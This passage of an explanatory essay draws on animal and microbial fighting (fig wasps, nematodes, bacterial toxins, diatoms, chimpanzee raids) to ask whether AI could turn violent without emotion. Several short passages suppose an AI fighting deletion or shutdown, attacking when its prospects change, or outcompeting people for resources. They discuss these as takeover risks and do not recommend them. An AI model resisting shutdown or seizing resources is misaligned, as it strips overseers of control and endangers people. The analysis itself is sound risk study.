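| 1 | 9 | 1 | 0.11 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

As F nears zero, neither side has a reason to give up, however poor its chances. A wingless male fig wasp is close to this position. If he retreats, he may find another female, but only in the same fig and before the females leave.

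Enquist and Leimar found that the usual restraints on fighting then have little effect. An animal may still learn from assessing its opponent that it is the weaker one, but it has no reason to leave if leaving is worth nothing.

Kinship also does less to prevent fatal fights as the future loses value. Cronin and Monnin (2010), in *Self-sacrifice in 'desperado' contests between relatives*, give Enquist and Leimar's condition for fatal fighting as F/V < 1 − *r*, where F is the value of the future, V is the value of the contested resource, and *r* is relatedness (0 for strangers and one half for full brothers). If F is 60% of V, only strangers meet the condition, but if F is 10% of V, full brothers meet it too.

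Grafen showed that respect for ownership helps to undermine itself through the desperado effect. It leaves newcomers with little to lose, and it makes a territory more valuable because whoever wins it can expect to keep it. Where animals ignore ownership and territories change hands often, an animal that loses a fight has a reason to stay alive, because it may hold a territory later.

The effect does not apply to male speckled wood butterflies. They compete for patches of sunlight on the forest floor, but an intruder loses little by leaving, because each patch disappears within hours and others form.

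Grafen calls a difference between rivals "divisive" if respecting it would leave some animals on the losing side for the rest of their lives. Adult body size is one example. A rule that always favoured the young would also be divisive, because an ageing animal could expect only to lose from then on.

### Do brothers spare each other?

Under Hamilton's theory of kin selection, brothers should fight less than unrelated males. Relatives share genes, so an animal can spread its own genes by helping a relative to breed. According to Hamilton's rule, natural selection favours restraint when *rb* > *c*, where *r* is the relatedness between the two animals, *b* is the benefit to the relative and *c* is the loss to the animal that holds back. Hamilton suggested that fig wasps would fight less in species where the males sharing a fig were more closely related.

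Stuart West and colleagues, including Murray, tested this in 2001 on the 25 Malaysian species. If only one mother lays eggs in a fig, all the males in it are brothers, and males are less related when more mothers lay there. The team estimated relatedness from the proportion of males, because mothers produce more sons when they share a fig. A lone mother does best with few sons, since they would compete only with each other.

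Pollinating species tend to have large broods and peaceful males, but they may share both traits simply because they descend from the same ancestors. To allow for this, West and colleagues compared differences between related branches of the family tree, which reduced the 25 species to 16 comparisons.

Estimated relatedness explained only 6% of the variation in average injuries, which could easily be due to chance. The average number of females in a fig, which ranged from fewer than 2 to more than 570, explained 28%. Males had fewer injuries in species with more females per fig. This fits the theory, because a male who loses one of two females to a rival loses half the mates he could ever have, while a male who loses one of 500 can find another.

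The evidence is weaker for the worst injuries. Across all 16 comparisons, the link between the number of females and the share of severely injured males had a *p*-value of 0.10, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The *p*-value fell just below that, to 0.047, when the team left out comparisons among pollinating species, in which they had seen no fighting.

West, Pen and Griffin, in *Cooperation and Competition between Relatives*, explain why kinship might make no difference. A male who spares his brother helps him mate, but each mating the brother gains is lost by another male in the same fig who is, on average, just as closely related. The 2001 paper added this competition to Hamilton's rule. Let *B* be the benefit to the spared relative if relatives did not compete with each other, and let *a* run from 0, when competition is spread over the whole population, to 1, when it is entirely local.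 The benefit in Hamilton's rule is then *b* = *B* − *a*(*B* − *c*).

Suppose *B* is five times *c*. If *a* is 0, selection favours restraint whenever *r* is above one fifth. If *a* is one half, *r* has to be above one third. Inside a fig, *a* is 1, so *b* shrinks to *c*, and *r* would have to be greater than 1, which is impossible.

This explanation differs from Enquist and Leimar's, which depends on males having little future. Fig wasps meet both conditions, so the comparison cannot show which one matters more. It also does not show how often males kill their brothers. Cook, Reuter and colleagues point out in *Fighting in fig wasps* that brothers may not share a fig, or that males may be unable to recognise them.

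*Dispersal and fighting in male pollinating fig wasps* (2003) reported that fighting between brothers had evolved several times in these wasps. For more than two decades, biologists had believed that the males, which are often brothers, never fought. Nelson and Greeff later linked the fighting to a high ratio of males to females.

### Stakes within a species

Stakes and violence are less closely linked within a single species. Murray (1987), in *The closed environment of the fig receptacle*, studied *Philotrypesis pilosa*, a parasitic fig wasp. As he had predicted, the total harm from fighting was highest when a fig held an intermediate number of males. Males seldom meet when there are few of them, and when there are many, a male who defeats one rival still faces all the others. Murray also expected the harm to peak at an intermediate number of females, but it rose with their number and did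 not follow the ratio of females to males. He saw no sign that males fought their relatives less fiercely.

The results of experiments on other wasps with short-lived, violent males also conflict. In *Lethal Male Combat of Anastatus japonicus*, Ali, Avila and colleagues (2025) studied a wasp that develops inside the eggs of other insects. Males live about five days, and females mate only once. The males fought most fiercely when the researchers put virgin females in with them, and relatedness had no detectable effect on the fighting.

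*Beyond sex allocation* reports that in a similar wasp, *Melittobia australica*, males kill most of their competitors but fight no harder over virgins than over females that have already mated. This may be because a male's life is so short and his chances to mate are so few that he does best to attack every rival without checking what he could gain. If so, males evolved a fixed readiness to fight because the stakes were high over many generations, and the stakes of a particular contest no longer affect it.

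Females of some pollinating species kill each other too. A female *Pegoscapus* wasp pushes into a fig through a tunnel so tight that it can tear off her wings, and she will probably never lay eggs anywhere else. In a Panamanian species, two females may lock jaws and push each other for hours. Science News reports that researchers studying a Brazilian species found 31 decapitated females among 84 wasps. The Conversation's *Every time a fig is born there is a wasp massacre* reports that, on average, three times as many females competed for each fig in Brazil as in Panama. Because these are different species, crowding may not be the only reason their fights differ.

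Dunn et al. (2015) note that these females have already mated, so they don't need to compete for males. They fight over flowers to lay their eggs in. So Pinker's suggestion that AI might develop "along female lines" would be little comfort if the AI had as much at stake as these wasps do.

### Worms that kill

Nematodes offer a more direct test, because researchers can put two males together and count the deaths. *Steinernema longicaudum* invades and kills an insect, then breeds in its body. The founding males meet few rivals, and one that kills them all could father the first generation of a colony that may reach 300,000 worms. Males born later in the same body have many more rivals, often close relatives, so killing one gains them little.

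In *Lethal Fighting in Nematodes Is Dependent on Developmental Pathway*, Zenner, O'Callaghan and Griffin (2014) raised founding and later-generation males alone in drops of insect blood, then paired males of the same kind. Within 24 hours, at least one male had died in 58% of the 83 founding pairs, compared with 13% of the 96 later-generation pairs. At most 3% of males kept alone died. A male kills by coiling his tail around a rival and squeezing, much as he grips a female to mate.

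Being raised alone and kept in a small drop with no way out may have made the worms more violent than usual. But when founding males grew up in mixed groups, about 55% of them still died, compared with 6% of the females. Inside insects, death rates among males were lower, and they fell when more than 50 males were present.

Results from the same worm contradict the fig wasp results on kinship. In *Higher relatedness mitigates mortality in a nematode with lethal male fighting*, Kapranas, Maher and Griffin (2015) put males together in groups of six, drawn from one, two, three or six family lines. More males died in groups with more lines. Inside insects, the share of males dead or paralysed was also higher when the worms came from several lines, though the difference in deaths alone could have been due to chance. The number of females had no effect. Kapranas and colleagues concluded that males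 recognise their kin, and that restraint towards relatives can still be an advantage where competition is extreme. Males can therefore still show some restraint when the future has little value to them.

### Ants and loons

When a colony of the ant *Aphaenogaster senilis* loses its queen, it raises a few replacements, usually full sisters, and only one can survive. The later-born queens give way to the first-born without fighting, and the workers kill them. These queens should fight to the death, because they almost never have another chance to breed. Yet they gave way even when researchers had removed one of the first-born's jaws so that she could not bite properly.

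Cronin and Monnin's explanation is that a queen who dies can still pass on genes through her sister, unless a fight kills them both. Full sisters in this species have a relatedness of 0.75. If the second queen gives way, she gains 0.75V through her sister. If she fights at even odds, she can expect half of V through her own offspring and half of 0.75V through her sister's, or 0.875V in total. If there is a chance *d* that both queens die, her expected total falls to 0.875V(1 − *d*). Giving way is better whenever *d* exceeds one seventh, or about 14%.

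The explanation is plausible, but Cronin and Monnin built the model to fit behaviour they already knew about. The model also predicts that a much stronger second queen will fight, and the experiment with the injured first-born did not support this. Cronin and Monnin suggest that sisters usually differ so little in strength that queens never evolved the ability to assess it. Workers might also keep later queens weak by underfeeding them as larvae.

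The ants show why the value of the future has to include more than personal survival. If people decided to delete an AI that cared only about staying switched on, it would have almost nothing to lose by fighting. But an AI in the same position whose goal was to cure a disease might lose a great deal, if a successor could finish the work and a fight would ruin the laboratory.

Common loons depart from the theory in the opposite direction, because they kill each other even when they seem to have good chances of breeding later. These diving birds breed on North American lakes, where intruders often take territories by force. The previous owner dies in about a third of takeovers by males, while females seldom fight to the death, according to a project summary on Grantome, a database of research grants. Loons live for many years and territories are plentiful, so a beaten male should be able to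 leave and breed elsewhere. Piper (2012) notes in *Loons and Deadly Combat* that deadly battles occur mainly in animals such as fig wasps and spiders.

One hypothesis is that the male loons that fight to the death are old and declining, with few breeding seasons left. If so, they are more like fig wasps than the average lifespan of a loon suggests. But researchers would need to measure age and condition independently of the fighting. If they inferred a male's poor future from his fighting to the death, no fatal fight could count against the theory.

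### Where the aggression comes from

Male fig wasps are more violent in species with fewer females per fig. This scarcity helps to explain why violent males evolved in some species and not others, which a hatred of rivals would not explain by itself. Nobody knows whether a fig wasp feels anything like anger, but the comparison across species does not depend on the answer.

But the most violent fig wasp species do have an aggressive motive, in the sense of a state that makes an attack more likely. They have a readiness to attack and bodies built for killing. Their peaceful relatives lack these weapons. So we cannot learn from fig wasps what an agent without that readiness would do if it had as much to gain.

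The nematode experiment is some evidence that the readiness matters. Every male met a single rival in the same kind of drop, so their immediate situations were alike. Yet pairs of founding males were more than four times as likely to end with a death as pairs of later-generation males. The difference came from how the males had developed, which in nature predicts how many rivals they will face. Zador and LeCun could fairly point out that most later-generation males left a rival alive, although killing him would have removed their only competitor.

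High stakes could lead a machine to attack only through some process other than evolution. Training that rewarded attacks could make it ready to fight, much as evolution did with the wasps. A planning system could change its behaviour as soon as its prospects changed, for instance when it learned that people would shut it down the next day. Researchers have since tested language models in simulated nuclear crises with deadlines, where waiting can also mean losing everything.

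## Microbes that poison or starve their rivals

Bacteria have no nervous system, so they cannot hate a rival or enjoy dominating it, but they constantly kill each other, mostly over food and space. Other microbes wipe out a competitor just by using up a nutrient that both need. We can't rule out that something like anger plays a part with fig wasps, but we can with microbes, which makes them the cleanest biological test of whether competition can kill without emotion.

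### Toxins and spears

Some bacteria kill by releasing poison into their surroundings. The best-studied poisons are colicins, proteins that strains of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* use against other *E. coli*. Some colicins make holes in the victim's membrane and others cut up its DNA. A cell usually has to burst to release its colicin. This kills it, so any benefit goes to its surviving clones, which carry a protein that makes them immune. *Inflammation Fuels Colicin Ib-Dependent Competition of Salmonella Serovar Typhimurium and E. coli* reports that, on average, 30% of natural *E. coli* populations make colicins. Only a small fraction of the cells in those populations produce the toxin.

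Other weapons work only on contact. *The ecological impact of a bacterial weapon* (Gallegos-Monterrosa and Coulthurst, 2021) describes one, the type VI secretion system, which resembles the tail of a virus that infects bacteria. The cell builds a hollow tube with a sharp tip inside a sheath. The sheath contracts and drives the tube, loaded with toxic proteins, out of the cell and into a neighbour. The cell then takes the used sheath apart and builds another from the pieces. About a quarter of sequenced Gram-negative bacteria, a very large group, have genes for this weapon.

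The spear's reach is so short that its victims' bodies can block it. In a computer model from *The evolution of the type VI secretion system as a disintegration weapon* (Smith, Vettiger and colleagues, 2020), dead cells piled up into "corpse barriers" that sheltered the living cells behind them. Released toxins travel further. The University of Oxford notes that a single bacterial species often carries both short- and long-range weapons, whereas animals tend to have one type of weapon, such as horns or tusks.

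### When killing a neighbour pays

Making a toxin slows a strain's growth, and cells often die releasing it. Toxin production can spread only if the surviving cells gain more from having fewer rivals than the strain loses through slower growth and cell deaths.

In a simple model, toxin-makers spread only if they are already common enough. Let *p* be their share of the population, and let *k* be the amount by which making the toxin lowers their growth rate. More toxin-makers produce more toxin, so suppose it kills sensitive cells at a rate of *ap*, where *a* measures the toxin's strength. The toxin-makers' share grows when *ap* exceeds *k*, that is, when *p* exceeds *k*/*a*. If *k* is 0.1 a day and *a* is 5 a day, they must make up more than 2% of the population, because below that share the toxin is too dilute to offset their slower growth.

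Lin Chao and Bruce Levin found a threshold of about this size in 1981. In liquid cultures, *E. coli* that made a colicin gained on sensitive cells only when they were more than about 2% of the mixture. In soft agar, a jelly where cells grow into separate colonies, the colicin producers gained even when they started as one cell in a million. The jelly keeps the toxin near the colony that made it, and that colony gets the food its victims would have eaten. In liquid, the toxin and the uneaten food spread through the whole culture.

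Killing also has to free something that the killer can use. *Metabolic ecology of microbiomes* explains that weapons should bring the greatest benefit against close competitors, because killing a neighbour that eats different food leaves the attacker with no more to eat. Colicins fit this pattern. They enter cells through particular surface receptors, so they work mainly on fairly close relatives, which tend to eat the same things. Clones of the attacker are immune, so an attack helps only where different strains live side by side.

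Many bacteria switch on their weapons when nutrients run short, which can be a sign that rivals are close. In the hawk–dove game, abundance can increase fighting by making the prize worth more. The two results are compatible because a shortage can also make each remaining bit of food worth more.

Nutrients can also determine which strains survive. Hol, Voges and colleagues, in *Nutrient-responsive regulation determines biodiversity in a colicin-mediated bacterial community*, put three strains of *E. coli* into a tiny artificial habitat with many separate patches. One strain made a colicin, one was sensitive to it, and one was resistant but made none. The available nutrients affected how fast the toxin-making strain released its colicin, and that rate determined whether all three strains coexisted or the sensitive one died out. In a well-mixed flask, however, the community quickly lost its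 diversity. Gee and Sharp (2026), in *Bacterial weaponry and the ecological factors of competitive success*, add that environmental stress and the identity of the competitors help determine whether a weapon is worth using.

Bacteria seem to be much more violent than animals. In *The Evolution and ecology of bacterial warfare* (2019), Elisa Granato, Thomas Meiller-Legrand and Kevin Foster argue that this is probably because bacteria often grow in dense communities of many strains, where cells benefit from holding their ground and fighting beside their clones. But the biologists also admit that nobody understands well why bacteria carry so many weapons or use them so often.

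The value of the future helps to explain the most extreme tactic, mass suicide. In *The evolution of mass cell suicide in bacterial warfare*, Granato and Foster exposed *E. coli* to a rival strain's DNA-damaging colicin, and 85% of the cells burst and released toxins of their own. They found that the rival's toxin would have killed these cells anyway, so natural selection would not necessarily remove such a high rate of suicide. The cells had no future to lose, like a male fig wasp in a fig full of rivals, and any harm they did to the attacker could help their surviving clones.

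### Bacteria that strike back

The cholera bacterium, *Vibrio cholerae*, fires its type VI spears continually and in random directions. *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, a common microbe that causes hospital infections, mostly fires only after something hits it. In 2013 Marek Basler, Brian Ho and John Mekalanos mixed the two species to find out whether *Pseudomonas* aims at its attackers.

The researchers used *Pseudomonas* cells that make more of the weapon than usual, and disabled the weapon in some strains of each species. One *Pseudomonas* toxin damages the cell wall and makes victims swell from rods into balls, so the researchers could count them under a microscope. The table gives the average number of round cholera cells in a square 0.03 millimetres wide.

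| *Pseudomonas* | Cholera | Round cholera cells |
|---|---|---|
| Armed | Armed | 30 |
| Armed | Disarmed | 1.1 |
| Disarmed | Armed | 0.03 |

Carrying the weapon made cholera cells far more likely to become victims. When the team grew the species together for longer, about 100 times as many disarmed cholera cells as armed ones survived. They then mixed armed and disarmed cholera together with *Pseudomonas*. Across 60 fields of view, they counted 1,010 round cells of the armed strain and only 30 of the disarmed one. *Pseudomonas* with normal levels of the weapon was just as selective, with counts of 571 and 9.

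*Pseudomonas* normally picks out armed cholera cells because they have hit it, not because they are more fragile. Basler and colleagues tested whether they were more fragile by using a mutant *Pseudomonas* that fires all the time but cannot aim at an attacker. At equal numbers, the mutant killed hardly any cholera. When it outnumbered cholera ten to one, it killed some, armed and disarmed alike. Normal *Pseudomonas* also left about 1,000 times fewer survivors of another attacker, *Acinetobacter baylyi*, when those cells were armed than when they were disarmed. It largely ignored *E. coli* that had no type VI weapon, although cholera killed the same bacteria at least 100,000 times more effectively.

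Basler and colleagues compared this behaviour to tit-for-tat, a strategy in repeated games that begins by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. In those games, tit-for-tat can prevent conflict because a player who expects retaliation has a reason not to attack. But the cholera cells in the experiment kept firing in arbitrary directions until they died. Retaliation helped *Pseudomonas* by removing its attackers while leaving harmless neighbours alone, but it did not deter attacks.

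*The evolution of strategy in bacterial warfare via the regulation of bacteriocins* finds, through modelling, that responding to a rival's toxin is a very successful strategy because it makes attacks efficient, not because it leads to peace. A strain that waits for signs of a rival avoids poisoning empty space, and then attacks at full strength. Retaliation could still act as a deterrent over many generations if strains that attacked left fewer descendants than strains that held back, but the modelling suggests the opposite.

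Waiting to be attacked before firing is also risky. *The evolution of tit-for-tat in bacteria via the type VI secretion system* (Smith, Brodmann and colleagues, 2020) modelled cells that return one shot for each shot they receive. These cells did poorly because their opponents always struck first. Retaliation worked well if the cells fired back several times for every hit.

Some invented numbers show why. Suppose each hit kills with a probability of 20%. The attacker fires once, and the victim fires back if it is still alive. With one return shot, the victim dies 20% of the time and the attacker 16% (0.8 × 0.2). With three return shots, the attacker's chance of dying rises to about 39% (0.8 × (1 − 0.8³)). But if each hit kills with a probability of 90%, the attacker's risk cannot exceed 10%, however many shots the victim has, because the victim seldom survives to fire back, as happened in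 Maynard Smith and Price's simulation.

*Pseudomonas* can wait for a rival to attack first because it is hard to kill. In Basler's experiments, cholera's spears barely reduced its numbers. Tejada-Arranz, Plack and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms of Pseudomonas aeruginosa resistance to type VI secretion system attacks*, reduced the activity of its genes to find which ones protect it, and traced part of the resistance to a set of genes controlled by one regulatory system. CORDIS's *Diving into the rules and strategies of bacterial warfare*, a summary of EU-funded research, concludes more generally that holding back works for bacteria that can survive an attack and retaliate with greater force.

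### Why provocation backfires

A toxin that injures a rival without killing it can set off a counterattack. *Costs and benefits of provocation in bacterial warfare* (Gonzalez, Sabnis and colleagues, 2018) studied this with mathematical models and with *E. coli* strains that made different toxins called colicins. Some colicins provoke the rival strain into making more of its own toxin, while others harm it without triggering this response. When two strains met, the one with a provoking toxin usually did worse than one with a nonprovoking toxin, because it drew a much stronger counterattack.

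The outcome could reverse when a third strain was present. Dunning's *Bacteria can ‘divide and conquer’ to vanquish their enemies* describes one set of colonies in which a strain was resistant to the toxins of both its competitors, but took over only when its own toxin provoked the other two into poisoning each other. Gonzalez and colleagues got a similar effect with antibiotics, which can provoke strains into attacking each other even though no bacterium has attacked first.

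The difference between the two species comes partly from their weapons. *Pseudomonas* builds its spear where its surface was damaged, so it usually hits the cell responsible, whereas a colicin spreads to any nearby cells. A retaliator that cannot aim will harm bystanders, and a third party can benefit from that.

Against a single rival, an attacker does worst when its attack is strong enough to trigger a response but too weak to prevent it. This resembles deterrence, since the attacker loses by attacking, but a bacterium does not foresee the loss. A strain that provokes a stronger rival loses each time they meet, and it changes only through mutation and selection.

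### How one species starves another

Diatoms are single-celled algae that build glassy shells from silicate, a dissolved form of silicon. Like many microbes, they can eliminate a competitor without touching or detecting it. The ecologist David Tilman worked out a rule that predicts which species will survive when several depend on the same scarce nutrient. Each species needs a minimum level of the nutrient, called R*, for its growth to make up for its losses. The species with the lowest R* keeps growing until it has drawn the nutrient down to that level, at which the populations of all the others shrink.

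In a common model, a species grows at a rate of *r*R/(K + R), where R is the nutrient level, *r* is the species' maximum growth rate, and K is the nutrient level at which it grows at half that rate. If it loses a fraction *m* of its cells each day, growth equals losses at the nutrient level R* = K*m*/(*r* − *m*).

Two imaginary species each lose cells at a rate of 0.2 a day. The fast species has *r* = 1 and K = 4, so its R* is 4 × 0.2/0.8, or 1. The frugal species has *r* = 0.6 and K = 1, so its R* is 0.2/0.4, or 0.5. The table gives their growth per day after losses.

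| Nutrient level | Fast species | Frugal species |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | +0.63 | +0.37 |
| 1 | 0 | +0.10 |
| 0.5 | −0.09 | 0 |

The fast species pulls ahead at first, while food is plentiful. When the nutrient has fallen to 1, the fast species can only hold its numbers steady, but the frugal one keeps growing and lowers the level further. At 0.5, the fast species loses about 9% of its cells a day. If it had a million cells at that point, it would be down to one in about 155 days.

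Tilman, Mark Mattson and Sara Langer tested the rule in 1981 with two diatoms from Lake Michigan, *Asterionella formosa* and *Synedra ulna*. Grown alone with a regular supply of silicate, each species reached a steady population and held the silicate at a low level, but *Synedra* brought it lower. When the two grew together in warm water, *Synedra* drew the silicate down too low for *Asterionella* to maintain itself, and *Asterionella* disappeared, as the measurements on each species alone had predicted. Below about 20 °C, *Asterionella* needed less silicate than *Synedra* and won instead.

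*Synedra* gained from its rival's disappearance in these flasks, but it did not attack the rival. It would have taken up the same silicate if it had been alone. People could suffer the same kind of loss if machines outbid them for land and energy.

Two species can share nutrients without one starving the other if each is short of a different nutrient. Tilman's rule in this form applies when one resource limits every species. In experiments Tilman published in 1977, *Asterionella* needed less phosphate than another diatom, *Cyclotella*, but more silicate. *Asterionella* won when both were short of phosphate, and *Cyclotella* won when both were short of silicate. At ratios in between, each species ran short of a different nutrient and so held back its own growth more than its rival's, and both survived.

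A weaker competitor can also survive in a separate place, since *Synedra* cannot lower the silicate in a pond it has not reached. A changing environment may also protect it. If the two imaginary species began to lose cells at 0.5 a day instead of 0.2, the fast one would need a nutrient level of 4 and the frugal one a level of 5, so the fast one would win. If conditions kept switching before either species died out, both could last. In 1961 the ecologist G. Evelyn Hutchinson proposed such changes as a reason why so many plankton species share a lake while competing for so few nutrients.

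### Is microbial warfare only a metaphor?

A sceptic could object that words such as "attack", "retaliation" and "provocation", which come from human conflict, imply motives that microbes lack. For *Pseudomonas*, the objection is partly right. What Basler and colleagues call a counterattack is a chain of chemical reactions. Sensor proteins respond to damage in the cell's outer layers, an enzyme attaches phosphate to another protein, and a spear assembles where the damage occurred. The cell has no picture of an enemy, and *Pseudomonas* cells even "duel" with their sisters, which are immune to the toxins. George, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) found in *Initiation of H1-T6SS dueling between Pseudomonas aeruginosa* that these duels begin when one cell fires a second kind of type VI weapon at its neighbour.

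The killing itself is literal. Bacteria use substantial resources to make weapons, kill competitors with them and take the food that the dead leave behind, all without anger, hatred or any wish to dominate. Deadly fighting therefore does not require such feelings.

But bacteria do have something like an aggressive motive, in the weaker sense of a state that makes an attack more likely. DNA damage makes *E. coli* much more likely to release toxins. Natural selection produced both the weapon and its trigger, so Zador and LeCun could accept all of these experiments and still say that a machine without that history would have neither. The diatoms are harder for them to dismiss, because *Asterionella* died out even though *Synedra* has no weapon and no tendency to attack. That was not a fight in the ordinary sense, though, so neither example shows an attack by something that had not evolved a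 tendency to attack.

Tilman's arithmetic applies to any population that keeps expanding on a shared resource, whether it consists of algae, companies or copies of a program. Such a population can reduce the resource below the level others need. *Synedra* keeps dividing as long as it has silicate, but Russell's coffee robot needs nothing more once it has delivered the coffee, so it would stop long before it starved anyone. The comparison is therefore strongest for AI systems with open-ended goals, or for companies that keep building more AI systems as long as doing so is profitable.

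Microbes are a much poorer guide to what happens when rivals can think ahead. *Asterionella* could not notice the silicate falling and respond while it was still numerous, nor could it agree with *Synedra* to divide the supply. People can do both, for example by reserving land or electricity before a shortage begins. But while *Pseudomonas* attacks only after it has been hit, a program that plans could attack because it expected to be attacked or to lose a resource it still had. It could also consider the threat of retaliation before attacking, which cholera cells cannot do.

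## Chimpanzee raids

Male chimpanzees sometimes enter a neighbouring community's territory, find one of its members alone and beat it to death. Unlike bacteria, chimpanzees can judge their chances of winning before they attack, and they seldom start a fight they might lose. Their raids seem to contradict the hawk–dove game, in which a much weaker animal retreats and nobody gets hurt.

A chimpanzee community defends a shared territory, but its members spend the day in small parties that keep splitting up and merging. Males normally stay in their community for life and patrol its borders together. *Pre-emptive behaviour in a landscape of intergroup conflict* (Arbon and Radford, 2026) describes males entering a neighbour's territory silently, in single file, and moving towards the calls of the resident chimpanzees. The usual victim is a lone male or a mother with an infant. At Ngogo, a research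 site in Uganda's Kibale National Park, 10 to 20 chimpanzees often take part in a killing. John Mitani, a primatologist and co-founder of the project there, says in Popular Science's *Chimpanzees' brutal battle for territory leads to a baby boom* that he has seen victims die within 12 to 14 minutes.

Some attackers hold the victim still while others beat, twist or bite it. *Intergroup Aggression in Chimpanzees and War in Nomadic Hunter-Gatherers* (Wrangham and Glowacki, 2012) reports that victims suffer broken bones, castration and torn chests. Healthy victims resist fiercely, but the worst wounds observers have seen on the killers are scratches.

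Most encounters between communities involve no physical contact. One party hears another, and either the two call back and forth or one leaves. If several males on each side come face to face, they scream, charge and run back, sometimes for 45 minutes or more, and only occasionally touch each other. Wrangham and Glowacki infer that males avoid contact when the two sides are too evenly matched for an attack to be safe.

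### Do people cause the killing?

Some anthropologists argue that chimpanzees kill because people have disturbed them by clearing forest, hunting, spreading disease or giving them food. At Gombe in Tanzania, where observers first saw lethal attacks in the 1970s, Jane Goodall's team had been handing out bananas. *Lethal aggression in Pan is better explained by adaptive strategies than human impacts* (Wilson, Boesch and colleagues, 2014) tested this explanation with data from 18 chimpanzee communities, observed for a combined 426 years, and four communities of bonobos, a closely related ape.

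The team counted 152 killings by chimpanzees, in 15 of the 18 communities. Observers had seen 58 and inferred another 41 from strong evidence, such as a body covered in bite wounds. The other 53 were only suspected, for instance because a healthy animal had vanished. Of the 99 killings seen or inferred, 62 had victims from a different community. Males made up 92% of the attackers. In 30 killings between communities, the team could count the adults and adolescents on both sides, and the attackers outnumbered the defenders by a median of 8 to 1.

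If human disturbance causes killing, killings should be more common at disturbed sites. The team scored disturbance at each site from 5 to 20 by adding ratings for habitat damage, harassment, hunting, loss of predators and how used to people the chimpanzees were when research began. It also recorded the size of the protected area and whether researchers had fed the chimpanzees. It then compared statistical models that used these measures with models that used the number of adult males, population density and whether the chimpanzees were eastern or western.

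The best model used only the number of males and population density, and it had 6.8 times as much support as the model based on human disturbance. The highest rate of killing was at Ngogo, where the forest is relatively undisturbed and nobody has fed the chimpanzees. There were no killings at Bossou in Guinea, the site that people had changed most. Bossou's chimpanzees may have no neighbouring community to fight, though, which weakens this evidence. *Chimpanzee violence is a serious topic* (Wrangham 2010) gives this isolation as a likely reason why nobody has recorded killings there.

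Some of the findings depend on which cases the team included. Only density had a clear effect when the team left out Ngogo, and only the number of males did when it added the suspected killings. None of the three measures of human disturbance had a clear effect either way. Critics writing in Prosocial World's *Chimpanzee violence explained* reply that habitat destruction, crop raiding and poaching have a long history that is particular to each place, and that chimpanzees adapt to it. A single score could well miss such a history. But local disturbance is a poor explanation for Ngogo, which has the most killings and little disturbance.

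### Why a large advantage can lead to killing

In *Evolution of Coalitionary Killing* (1999), the anthropologist Richard Wrangham set out the main evolutionary explanation, the imbalance-of-power hypothesis, which he applied to wolves and humans as well as chimpanzees. It holds that natural selection favours killing neighbours under two conditions. The groups must be hostile to each other, as when they compete for territory, and their members must travel in parties that vary enough in size for one side to sometimes kill without getting hurt.

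Attacking a rival is better than leaving it alone when the attacker's expected gain from the rival's death is greater than the harm it can expect to suffer in the attack. That harm depends on how many attackers there are. Suppose a serious injury counts as 100 units of harm. In an even fight with a 50% chance of injury, the expected harm is 50 units. If eight attackers surround one victim and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of injury, the expected harm to each is only 0.1 units. A gain of 0.2 units would then justify the raid, while an even fight would require a gain more than 250 times as large.

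The hawk–dove game assumes that the weaker side can leave, but chimpanzee raiders isolate their victim and hold him down. The game also assumes that the prize is worth the same whether the loser runs away or dies. In a raid, the attackers gain from the death itself, because the neighbouring community loses a male that could have defended its territory or joined a raid of its own. If they only drove him off, he could come back the next day with companions.

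The attackers' advantage is also temporary. Two communities may be equally strong overall, yet a party of 15 males from one may meet a lone male from the other. If the party lets him go, it may next meet him with 15 of his own companions. An attacker gains much less by killing a rival that will always be weak, because that rival would give way anyway.

An imbalance of power therefore tends to prevent killing when the weaker side can leave and poses no future threat, but makes killing more likely when the weaker side is trapped and would otherwise regain its strength. People facing a much more capable AI could be in either position.

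Chimpanzees seem to assess these odds. Arbon and Radford report that chimpanzees judge the number of rivals from the rivals' calls and approach only when their own party is larger. They also climb hills on the way to areas where communities meet, and rest quietly at the top, where they can hear farther. These behaviours reduce the risk of an even fight.

The anthropologists Sussman and Marshack objected that if a victim's weakness prompts killing, chimpanzees should kill whenever a large party meets a lone male. Wrangham replied that most such meetings are between members of the same community, who are not hostile to each other, so the hypothesis predicts no attack. The records largely support him, though 37 of the 99 killings with stronger evidence took place within a community. Chimpanzees could attack their companions on any day, but researchers at Kanyawara saw them meet neighbours on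 only 1.9% of days. If that figure is typical, a killing was nearly 90 times as likely on a day of contact with neighbours as on a day among companions.

An imbalance of power is therefore not enough without hostility, but the hypothesis leaves hostility undefined. It could be a feeling towards strangers, which would support the motive view. It could also be a difference in payoffs, because a living companion helps to defend the territory while a living neighbour competes for it. Among chimpanzees, the feeling and the difference in payoffs nearly always occur together.

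### Territory and births at Ngogo

The hypothesis holds only if the killers gain something, and the best evidence that they do comes from the Ngogo community. Between 1998 and 2008, Ngogo chimpanzees killed 21 neighbours, 13 of them in an area to the northeast. In 2009 the community moved into that area, adding 6.4 square kilometres, or 22%, to its territory.

In *Female fertility and infant survivorship increase following lethal intergroup aggression* (2025), Wood, Watts and colleagues compared births and infant deaths in the three years before the expansion with those in a three-year period after it. They started the second period eight months after the chimpanzees began using the new land, to allow for pregnancy.

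| | Three years before | Three years after |
|---|---|---|
| Births | 15 | 37 |
| Chance of an infant dying before age three | 41% | 8% |
| Expected offspring reaching age three, for a female living to 50 | 2.2 | 7.4 |

After allowing for age, Wood and colleagues estimated that a female was 2.3 times as likely to give birth in a given year as before, with a 95% range from 1.3 to 4.0. Having more females of breeding age therefore did not explain the rise in births. The males who did the killing benefited, because they and other males of the community fathered all the infants.

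Ngogo's fruit supply had been rising over the long term, which could have had the same effect without any killing. But Wood and colleagues found that the share of trees in fruit was no higher after the expansion than before it. They suggest that females ate better because they had more land and less competition from one another. Infants may also have survived better because the weakened neighbours killed fewer of them.

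This comparison covers one community before and after one expansion, so another cause that changed at about the same time could account for part of the difference. Infants' risk of death was an estimated 5.7 times as high before the expansion, but that estimate is very imprecise, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 21.5. However, the gains are so large, and the risk to the killers so small, that the raids could have been well worth it even if the expansion caused only a fraction of the improvement.

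### Killing former companions

The Ngogo community later split, and males began to kill chimpanzees they had lived with for years. The community had grown to almost 200 animals, in loose clusters whose members shared a territory and mated with one another. Parties from different clusters usually greeted and groomed each other when they met. This changed in June 2015, when a party from the Western cluster met one from the Central cluster (Zimmer, The New York Times, 2026). The chimpanzees screamed and fought until the Western party fled and the Central party chased it. The clusters then avoided each other for six weeks, which researchers had never seen before.

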